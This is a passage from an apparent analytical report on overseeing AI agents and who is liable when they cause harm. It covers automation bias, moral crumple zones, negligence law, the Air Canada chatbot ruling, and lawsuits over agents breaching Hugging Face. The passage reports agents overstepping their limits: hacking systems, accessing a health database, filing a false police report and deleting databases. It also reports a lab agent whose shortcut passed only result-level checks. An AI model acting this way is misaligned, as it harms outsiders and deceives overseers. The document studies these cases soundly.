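A stop can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. Perez writes that a court blocked the ban for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, though the department soon issued a similar ban. He cites an estimate that the ban cost the Gulf Coast about 60,000 jobs. The marketplace can avoid a smaller version of this mistake by pausing suspensions while its refund and support agents keep running.

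A manager who applies the formula only to the company's own losses will wait too long to stop the agent. The marketplace pays at least part of the cost of undetected fraud, but honest sellers bear most of the cost of wrongful suspensions. Any threshold should therefore include harm to outsiders at its full value, as the 6,000 euros does here.

### Who pays for a mistaken stop

Suppose the analyst pauses the agent for an hour, which loses the marketplace 2,000 euros, and the rise in suspensions turns out to have been caused by a real gang of fraudsters. If the company punishes the analyst, other analysts who fear for their jobs may wait until they are almost certain that an agent is faulty, when the company wants them to act at a chance of 8%. Stopping a healthy agent is a visible mistake, whereas someone who lets a faulty one run can usually say that the evidence was unclear.

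The organisation that runs the agent should bear the cost of a mistaken stop made in good faith, because it profits from the agent the rest of the time. It can also make mistaken stops rarer by improving its alerts, and less expensive by preparing a substitute.

One objection is that people will stop agents carelessly if they face no penalty for it. Railways have long dealt with this problem. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who pulls the alarm for fun can be fined, but one who reasonably mistakes steam for smoke should not be. The marketplace could apply the same test, judging the analyst by what they knew at seven on Friday, not by what everyone knew on Monday. It should still review every stop, mainly to find out whether the alert was at fault.

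Outsiders can lose money too. For example, a buyer might pay a fraudster whom the agent would have caught during that hour. The buyer had no say in the decision to halt the agent, so the marketplace should treat the loss like any other caused by a failure of its service. If the vendor's defective monitor triggered the halt, the marketplace can try to recover the money under its contract.

The question is hardest when a government orders the stop. Anthropic's models were unavailable to many users for more than two weeks in June 2026, and the company and its customers presumably bore the cost. Perez finds that current AI laws don't settle who is liable for a wrongful halt. He proposes that emergency orders should include reasons, expire quickly unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, and be open to prompt review. Making the government pay for every mistake could make officials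 afraid to order a stop. But if it never pays, they have little reason to end an order once the danger has passed. In one compromise, the company would bear the cost of a short first order, and the government would compensate it if officials extended the order without good evidence.

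## Human oversight in name only, and who takes the blame

After a weekend of wrongful suspensions, the marketplace might require a clerk to approve each suspension before it takes effect. The fraud agent would still choose which sellers to suspend, but the clerk's name would go on the record. Sellers and managers would then know whom to ask when something went wrong, though the clerk might not be able to give them a useful answer.

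The case against relying on such a clerk runs as follows.

1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and change.
2. People who supervise fast software often can do neither.
3. So naming a supervisor does not by itself make anyone accountable for what the software does.

### Is blame fair only with foresight and control?

Taken literally, this principle excuses too much. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel can't see or steer, but most people would blame the driver for setting out exhausted. A doctor who never thought to ask about allergies is also at fault, because a careful doctor would have asked. A better version is that people deserve blame only for what they could reasonably have foreseen and changed, either at the time or earlier.

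Even if the clerk agreed to answer for the agent by taking the job, agreeing doesn't make the clerk able to do it. If the faulty agent proposes 70 suspensions an hour, the clerk has to judge 560 in an eight-hour shift.

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that US investigators considered her the main cause of the crash. They found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so she deserved some blame. But Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

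### What supervisors miss

Pilots have supervised automation for longer than almost anyone. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, report that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that spare time lets their skills decline. US certification guidance requires an autopilot to leave the pilot three seconds to start correcting a malfunction during cruise and one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

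Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over other evidence, or to overlook a problem because the computer hasn't flagged it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

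Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests or warnings that they stop reading them. In a 2006 review of hospital studies, Van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were justified because the alerts were irrelevant, which is probably how the habit forms. A clerk who has approved 500 correct suspensions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

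Governments rely heavily on human supervisors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the supervising these policies expect. Green also argues that the policies can do harm, because an official's presence makes a flawed algorithm look safe and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

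Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, accepts that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight, but criticises researchers for generalising from highly stylised experiments. Goldenfein also objects to treating all overseers alike, because someone who makes a final decision has a different job from someone who operates a system.

### Scientists checking agents

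*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) is a study of workplace oversight for the research institute Data & Society. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory and followed its team's discussions, taking field notes from October to December 2025. They also interviewed people who build and use agents. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory tasks by methods that scientists would accept. The team wrote repeatable tasks, ran the agents under fixed conditions, and then examined the results and logs.

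In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted range, and the scientists at first counted the task as a success. When they reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly's data to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. A supervisor who checked only the result would have approved it.

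Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical either. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words.

A simple graph worked better. For another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. If they didn't, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong. But the graph still looked plausible if the agent placed every label one video frame off.

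Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components:

- Knowledge: the supervisor understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the supervisor can see and interpret what the agent is doing.
- Control: the supervisor can set limits on the agent's tools, data and actions.
- Intervention: the supervisor can pause, correct or undo the agent's work in time.

They found that the companies building agents focus on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

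We can't tell from one laboratory how often oversight fails elsewhere. But these supervisors were experts who knew the correct method and whose job was to find the agents' mistakes, so a clerk with a long queue would probably miss more. The graph is also evidence that people can supervise software well when someone has found the right thing for them to look at. The claim that supervisors often lack foresight and control therefore holds only for badly designed supervision, though much supervision seems to be badly designed.

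The conclusion follows, although naming a supervisor does give a suspended seller someone to question. But if that supervisor is a clerk who sees only a fraud score of 0.93, the clerk can tell the seller only that the score was high, and punishing the clerk won't make the next score more accurate.

### The moral crumple zone

The supervisor of an automated system often takes the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

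Elish's main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two junior pilots flying the aircraft. Both had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses. One pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The other tried to correct this, but the controls gave neither pilot any physical sense of what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and it restarted whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The French investigators described a combination of causes, while American news outlets concentrated on the pilots.

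The pilots made a basic error and could have recovered the aircraft. Elish argues that attention to their error hid the role of the people who had designed the controls, chosen the sensors and left the pilots with so little practice. Something similar happened after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because of misleading instrument readings about the water level. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

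Operators don't always take the blame. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The public didn't hear about the overdoses until nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. About a week after the Uber crash, a newspaper reported the local police chief's preliminary view that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish chose a handful of famous cases, which can't show how common the pattern is, but they are a good reason not to name a culprit in the first week after an accident.

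### How pilots kept the blame

Autopilots gradually took over more of the flying, but responsibility stayed with the pilot. In 1916 a newspaper announced in a headline that a new device made aircraft "foolproof". In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while its crew played cards and read books. A US regulation still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and Elish and Hwang found that courts have consistently upheld it.

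In a 1975 case, a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot. In 1962 a court rejected a claim against a manufacturer over a switch that a crew could apparently turn off by accident, because the manual had warned about the danger. Accident investigators reasoned similarly. In 1934 both engines of an airliner failed shortly after take-off, and the official cause was that the pilot had not tried to use the right fuel tank. The same report noted that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used.

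Elish and Hwang call the operator in such a system a "liability sponge", because one person absorbs liability for actions that many people and machines contributed to. The metaphor of a moral crumple zone also covers blame that never reaches a court. The pilots of Flight 447 took much of the public blame but faced no legal claim, because they died in the crash.

Courts didn't always side with the manufacturers. One appeal court upheld a verdict against an aircraft maker after finding enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. But aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that it is extremely rare for claimants to win against autopilot makers. Part of the reason must be that autopilots are generally reliable, but crashes also tend to destroy the evidence a claimant would need.

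### The responsibility gap

If the supervisor doesn't deserve the blame, perhaps nobody does, as the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways neither can predict, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible. The machine can't take responsibility either. Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes the gap as the difference between helping to cause an outcome and having the robust control over it that moral accountability requires.

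One reply, from an essay on AIhub, is that people chose the machine's permissions, designed its training and put it to work. People at the marketplace couldn't have predicted that the agent would suspend seller 4412 at 18:07, but they could have predicted that it would sometimes suspend honest sellers, and could have limited how many sellers it could suspend. Matthias concludes too quickly that people who can't predict a particular act can't be responsible for the harm it causes. However, this reply doesn't help when people took every reasonable precaution and the agent caused a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

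Another reply is that an organisation can be responsible even when none of its members is. At the marketplace, one employee may have shortened a test, another may have raised an alert threshold, and a third may have scheduled the update for a Friday. Each decision could have been reasonable given what that employee knew, while the company as a whole had enough information to see the danger. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations with their own decision-making procedures can be fit to be held responsible. But when many people contribute to a failure, it becomes hard to identify whose contributions mattered, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. An organisation also needs a person to explain its actions, so collective responsibility closes the gap only if the organisation has decided who will give the explanation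 and who will make the changes.

### Answering for an agent without controlling each act

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) replies to Matthias by separating the duty to answer for a harm from blame for it. In its example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. The agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would never have accepted this pattern, yet no single refusal would have alerted her to it. Approving every message herself would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

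Instead, she can do much of her supervising before the agent acts. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter (such as time for students), and when it must refer a decision to her. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what it did and revises these terms. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and intend it to complement live intervention, because the terms also determine when the agent must call a person in.

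If the agent still causes a harm that her role required her to guard against, she has to answer for it even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which they don't have when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. She therefore owes the students an explanation, and she is open to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The provider also has to answer if its system failed to follow her terms, but that does not reduce her duty.

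This account fills the gap with explanations but doesn't settle who should pay compensation. Baum and colleagues also recognise that an organisation could turn the written terms and inspections into "oversight theatre", which satisfies regulators without changing what the agent does. They would postpone using any high-risk system that can't support real oversight.

Their account covers a single person who sets the agent's terms, and they leave institutions to later work. At the marketplace, a manager rather than the clerk sets the terms, deciding the fraud-score threshold, whether to cap suspensions and when to install an update. By the same reasoning, the manager should answer for those choices, and the clerk only for how they carried out the review.

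### When it is fair to blame the clerk

The conditions for blaming a supervisor follow from the principle about foresight and control. To foresee a harm, the clerk needs to know what the agent is doing and how it fails. To prevent it, the clerk needs time to act and the power to intervene. The fourth condition, protection, is not on Passi and Singh's list. A clerk who could lose their job for using the power to intervene has that power only formally.

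| Condition | Clerk in name only | Clerk who can fairly answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sees a fraud score and an approval button | Sees the evidence behind the score, and how many suspensions the agent is proposing |
| Time | Has to clear every case, at up to 70 an hour | Has five minutes for each case, and the rest wait |
| Power | Can reject individual suspensions | Can also pause the agent |
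| Protection | Has to meet a target for cases cleared | Faces no penalty for a rejection or pause made in good faith |

A clerk who spends five minutes on each case can review 12 an hour, which is enough for the usual ten. If a faulty agent proposes 70 an hour and the clerk has to keep up, each case gets about 51 seconds. The clerk will probably approve most of them, so the oversight is in name only. If cases can wait, the queue grows by 58 an hour and reaches 20 in about 21 minutes. A queue that long is a clear sign of trouble, and the clerk can pause the agent before it has suspended more than a few honest sellers.

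If all four conditions are met and the clerk approves 200 suspensions unread to leave early, it is fair to blame the clerk. If the clerk reads a file carefully and makes a wrong decision because of convincing false evidence, they owe the seller an explanation but don't deserve blame. If the clerk approves cases unread because the target allows 51 seconds for each, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the target, though the clerk still should not claim to have read the files. The clerk also deserves some of the blame if they could safely have reported that the target was impossible and never did.

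The marketplace can also test whether the review works. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners check. The marketplace could slip 20 suspensions it knows are wrong into the clerk's queue. If the clerk catches only six, the review is probably missing most wrongful suspensions, and the marketplace should not present it to sellers as a safeguard. It should use the result to improve the review rather than to punish the clerk, because clerks who fear punishment may start rejecting anything doubtful, including suspensions of real fraudsters.

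Properly reviewing ten suspensions an hour, at five minutes each, takes 50 minutes of every hour, so covering the whole week would take at least four full-time clerks. A company that won't pay for this could drop the routine review, keep staff for appeals, and make a manager who controls the budget accountable for the agent's rules, caps and alerts. Honest sellers would lose a check that might have caught some mistakes, but the manager could no longer point to a clerk's approval when a seller asks why nobody stopped the agent.

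## When the deploying organisation is liable

The manager who sets the fraud agent's rules may owe seller 4412 an explanation, but the seller still has suppliers to pay. To get compensation from a court, the seller has to show either that the law treats the suspension as the marketplace's own act or that the marketplace was careless in letting it happen. The seller can't sue the agent, because software has no legal personality and owns no money.

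### How a machine's act becomes the organisation's

The simplest approach treats the agent as a tool. If a company's printer produces a wrong invoice, the company has sent a wrong invoice. This works well when the organisation meant to do roughly what the machine did, but less well when the machine does something unexpected. If a car's brakes fail without warning, the driver isn't usually liable just because the car is a tool. The victim normally has to show that the driver was careless.

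Liability is clearer in contract law. Under the US E-Sign Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew about it. If purchasing software orders 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000, the organisation that deployed it will probably have to pay for them.

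The main exception is for mistakes that the other side knew about, and it is hard to apply to software. In April 2017, a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market almost without orders. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether at a fallback price set by its programmer, about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by a majority. The court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, because the program had no knowledge of its own and always gave the same output for the same input. That method is less useful for an AI agent, which may make a deal that nobody had in mind when they set it up.

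The UN's trade law commission adopted a model law in 2024 that attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It has effect only where a country enacts it. An optional article would protect that person from an action they could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. Under that article, the employees who talked Anthropic's vending-machine agent into steep discounts might have lost them.

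The third approach compares the agent to an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. The comparison is attractive because the fraud agent does a clerk's job, on the marketplace's instructions and for its profit. It would also help seller 4412, who would no longer need to prove that anyone at the marketplace had been careless.

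Lawyers dispute the comparison because vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. Unlike a clerk, an agent owes no duty of care that it could breach, so strictly it commits no wrong for the organisation to be liable for. A court could get round this by asking whether a clerk who did the same thing would have been at fault, but that would be a new rule. The usual limits on vicarious liability are also hard to apply to an agent. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee's leak of colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. An agent has no personal motives or time off, so a court would have to decide whether deleting a database to fix a login problem is doing the job badly or not doing it at all.

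Critics also make a weaker objection, that a deployer can't train or discipline an AI model as it would a clerk. Courts have long accepted that an employer needn't control every detail of the work to be liable for it. Hospitals, for example, pay for their surgeons' mistakes without telling them how to operate.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on the subject treated the software as an instrument and avoided comparing it with staff. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for grieving relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no refunds after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied in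 time and sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but refused the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this argument implied that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024) reproduces the passage from an exchange between law professors. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

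Rivers then applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless statements that other people rely on. According to the law firm Lerners, Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, that Moffatt relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada objected that Moffatt could have followed the link, but Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Moffatt had asked for about C$880, and Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

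The ruling has little formal authority, because the tribunal only hears claims of up to C$5,000 and its decisions don't bind any court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. The analysis is superficial partly because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to decide how a careful airline would have tested one. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the ruling a small step beyond earlier law, which dealt with tools that gave answers their owners had programmed in advance.

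Moffatt would probably have won even if the airline had printed the wrong rule on a web page. The ruling is therefore good support for holding a company to what its software tells customers, but much weaker support for making a company pay whenever an agent does something unexpected.

### Negligence, element by element

A claimant who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

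A duty of care is rarely in doubt when someone is injured. A company that sends a delivery robot down a pavement owes one to pedestrians. Courts are much more reluctant to find a duty when the claimant has only lost money. In English and American law, such a claimant often can't sue in negligence without a special relationship, like the one between a customer and a company whose advice the customer relies on. Moffatt had that relationship. Seller 4412, who is missing 400 euros, would do better to sue for breach of contract or, as a sole trader, under the GDPR. Those claims also often depend on whether the company took reasonable care, which is the test for breach in negligence.

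Breach means doing less than a reasonable organisation would have done. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the size of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Courts seldom do this calculation, but it shows which facts matter.

Without an alert, the faulty fraud agent suspends 3,780 honest sellers over the weekend, which does 378,000 euros of harm at 100 euros each. With an alert that calls an analyst at any hour, the agent might stop after two hours, having suspended 120 sellers and done 12,000 euros of harm. Running the substitute process for the other 61 hours costs 500 euros an hour, or 30,500 euros, so the alert reduces the total loss by about 335,000 euros. If the alert and the on-call analyst cost 10,000 euros a year, Hand's test requires them once the yearly chance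 of such a weekend exceeds about 3%.

A claimant can't usually see inside the company, but missing controls can help to prove that it was careless.

| What was missing | What the claimant could argue | What the deployer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: nobody tracked hourly suspensions | A cheap alert would have revealed the fault on Friday evening | The fault changed no figure that a careful company would have tracked |
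| Review: nobody read complaints until Monday | Sellers had reported the fault, so the marketplace should have known | Complaints were no more common than on other weekends |
| A working stop: only an absent director could halt the agent | Staff saw the harm, and the company's own rules kept them from ending it | On what staff knew then, halting the agent would have done more harm |

If a company already uses a precaution elsewhere, that is strong evidence that it could have used it here. Amazon required a second approval for similar changes by human engineers, so it would struggle to argue that requiring one for its coding agent was impractical. A review in name only can also count against the company. If the marketplace gives its clerk 51 seconds per case, a claimant can argue that the marketplace knew it needed a review and chose not to pay for a proper one.

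Companies sometimes hesitate to fix a fault because the repair might look like a confession. US federal courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, though they may admit them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when that is disputed. Under that rule, Railway could extend its 48-hour delay after the PocketOS deletion without letting its customer use the change as proof of negligence.

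A missing control often helps a claimant only to the extent that it would have prevented the loss. A missing alert caused the suspension of 3,660 sellers. The other 120 would have lost their accounts before anyone could react, so they would need to point to another failure, such as an update that the marketplace released without testing. PocketOS couldn't blame the loss of its database on a slow stop button, but it could point to the token's broad access and the lack of a delay.

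### Do known incidents make later ones foreseeable?

A company isn't negligent for failing to prevent what nobody could have foreseen. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and don't require anyone to have predicted how it would happen. For the marketplace, that kind of harm is the suspension of honest sellers, which anyone running a fraud detector should expect now and then.

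Public incidents make it harder for deploying organisations to plead ignorance of the risks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profits filed against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November, lists several. They include an agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) adds a May attack on the software package registry RubyGems that independent researchers traced to OpenAI agents.

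These lists are weaker evidence than their length suggests. They include incidents that have little in common, such as a fraud detector sorting sellers and a research model breaking out of a hacking test. After any accident, a lawyer can probably find an earlier one that looks like a warning. The lists also leave out the many agent runs in which nothing went wrong, so a deployer can't use them to estimate how likely an incident is.

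The more closely a past incident resembles the new one, the stronger the evidence that the harm was foreseeable. After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, a company that gives a coding agent unrestricted access to its live database can hardly call the loss of that database unforeseeable. In Hand's terms, a close precedent might raise a careful company's estimate of the yearly risk from 1% to 5%, which would make the marketplace's alert a duty rather than an optional expense. A company's own near misses count for even more, because it can't claim ignorance of them. For example, OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the internet without permission weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

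### Intent in computer-crime law

Hacking laws, unlike negligence, usually require bad intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it unlawful to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. When an agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, it's unclear who accessed the computer and whether that person meant to.

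On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on who accesses a computer, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon had sued in November 2025 because Perplexity's Comet browser could shop on Amazon using the customer's own account. Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that collected Facebook data using passwords its users had shared. That ruling allowed a website to withdraw a company's permission even if the users consented. The trial court agreed with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial.

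The appeals court cancelled the order. It held that when a customer gives Perplexity's agent a task on Amazon, it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word to mean a person. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), McCarthy criticised the trial court's handling of the issue and welcomed the result.

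The decision is narrower than some headlines suggest. It concerned whether Amazon was likely to win, and the case has gone back to the trial court. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves other civil claims open. The decision also didn't depend on intent, since Comet's customers plainly wanted to visit Amazon.

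The ruling protects a vendor like Perplexity by treating the user as the one who acts, but this could leave a deployer liable. If the marketplace sends an agent to check a courier's website after the courier has forbidden it, the marketplace is the user, and the courier could sue it. Amazon had a commercial reason not to sue its own shoppers, but the courier might have no such reason to avoid suing the marketplace.

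Intent is harder to establish when an agent hacks a computer that nobody told it to touch. The marketplace's staff would have intended only to confirm some deliveries. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators in September that current law struggles with cybercrime that no human intended, according to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. Prosecutors still have some recourse, because US courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who suspected that an agent was breaking into websites and switched off its logs could be treated this way, but one who never thought about the possibility would not.

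### The suits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, is testing these ideas in California, where it sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing its agents to do so. LASST wants a court order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and changes how the company develops AI.

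LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend themselves by arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the argument that Rivers took Air Canada to be making. But a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else's negligence, and the hacking law still requires knowledge. OpenAI can still say that it didn't know its agents were inside Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced the breach.

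LASST's best reply is to point to what OpenAI did know, citing the allegations reported in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* that the company switched off safeguards that restrict hacking and then supervised the agents poorly. If the court accepts these allegations, they would be strong evidence of negligence. It is doubtful that they would show OpenAI acted "knowingly", unless the court finds that it knew its agents were likely to attack outsiders.

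Hugging Face, the obvious victim, isn't part of the case. LASST says the breach forced it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In 2023, California's Supreme Court let a medical association sue an insurer on the basis of a similar kind of loss, but OpenAI will presumably argue that LASST publicises AI dangers anyway. OpenAI calls the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

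Florida's case is broader. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and its alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction and added the agents' break-ins to the evidence. Among other things, the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that the state only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning and does not have to prove irreparable harm.

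OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. It answered the September motion by pointing out that it had already paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). In three other suits over the same shooting, the company argues that it isn't liable when criminals misuse factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

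So far the courts have ruled mainly on procedure. A federal judge returned Florida's case to the state courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times, late October) mentions the injunction request but no decision on it. The LASST case is likely to matter more to deployers, because OpenAI both built and deployed the agents.

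### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is meant to fill the gap in the law on intent. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to two groups. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the main provisions.

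| | Operators, including deployers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| Mental state | Knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes the damage | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Consequence | Criminal and civil liability | Criminal and civil liability |

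The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offence.

A deployer's liability depends heavily on what "knowingly" and "recklessly" refer to. If the operator only has to know that it is running an agent, nearly every deployer meets that condition, and a court would have to judge whether the agent itself was reckless. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, which is an odd test to apply to software. Alternatively, the operator may have to know that the agent is likely to do damage. 葉's report describes it this way, and Hawley's own explanation is similar. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that reading, the marketplace would not be liable if its agent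 hacked a courier without warning, but it would be if the company had ignored an earlier attempt.

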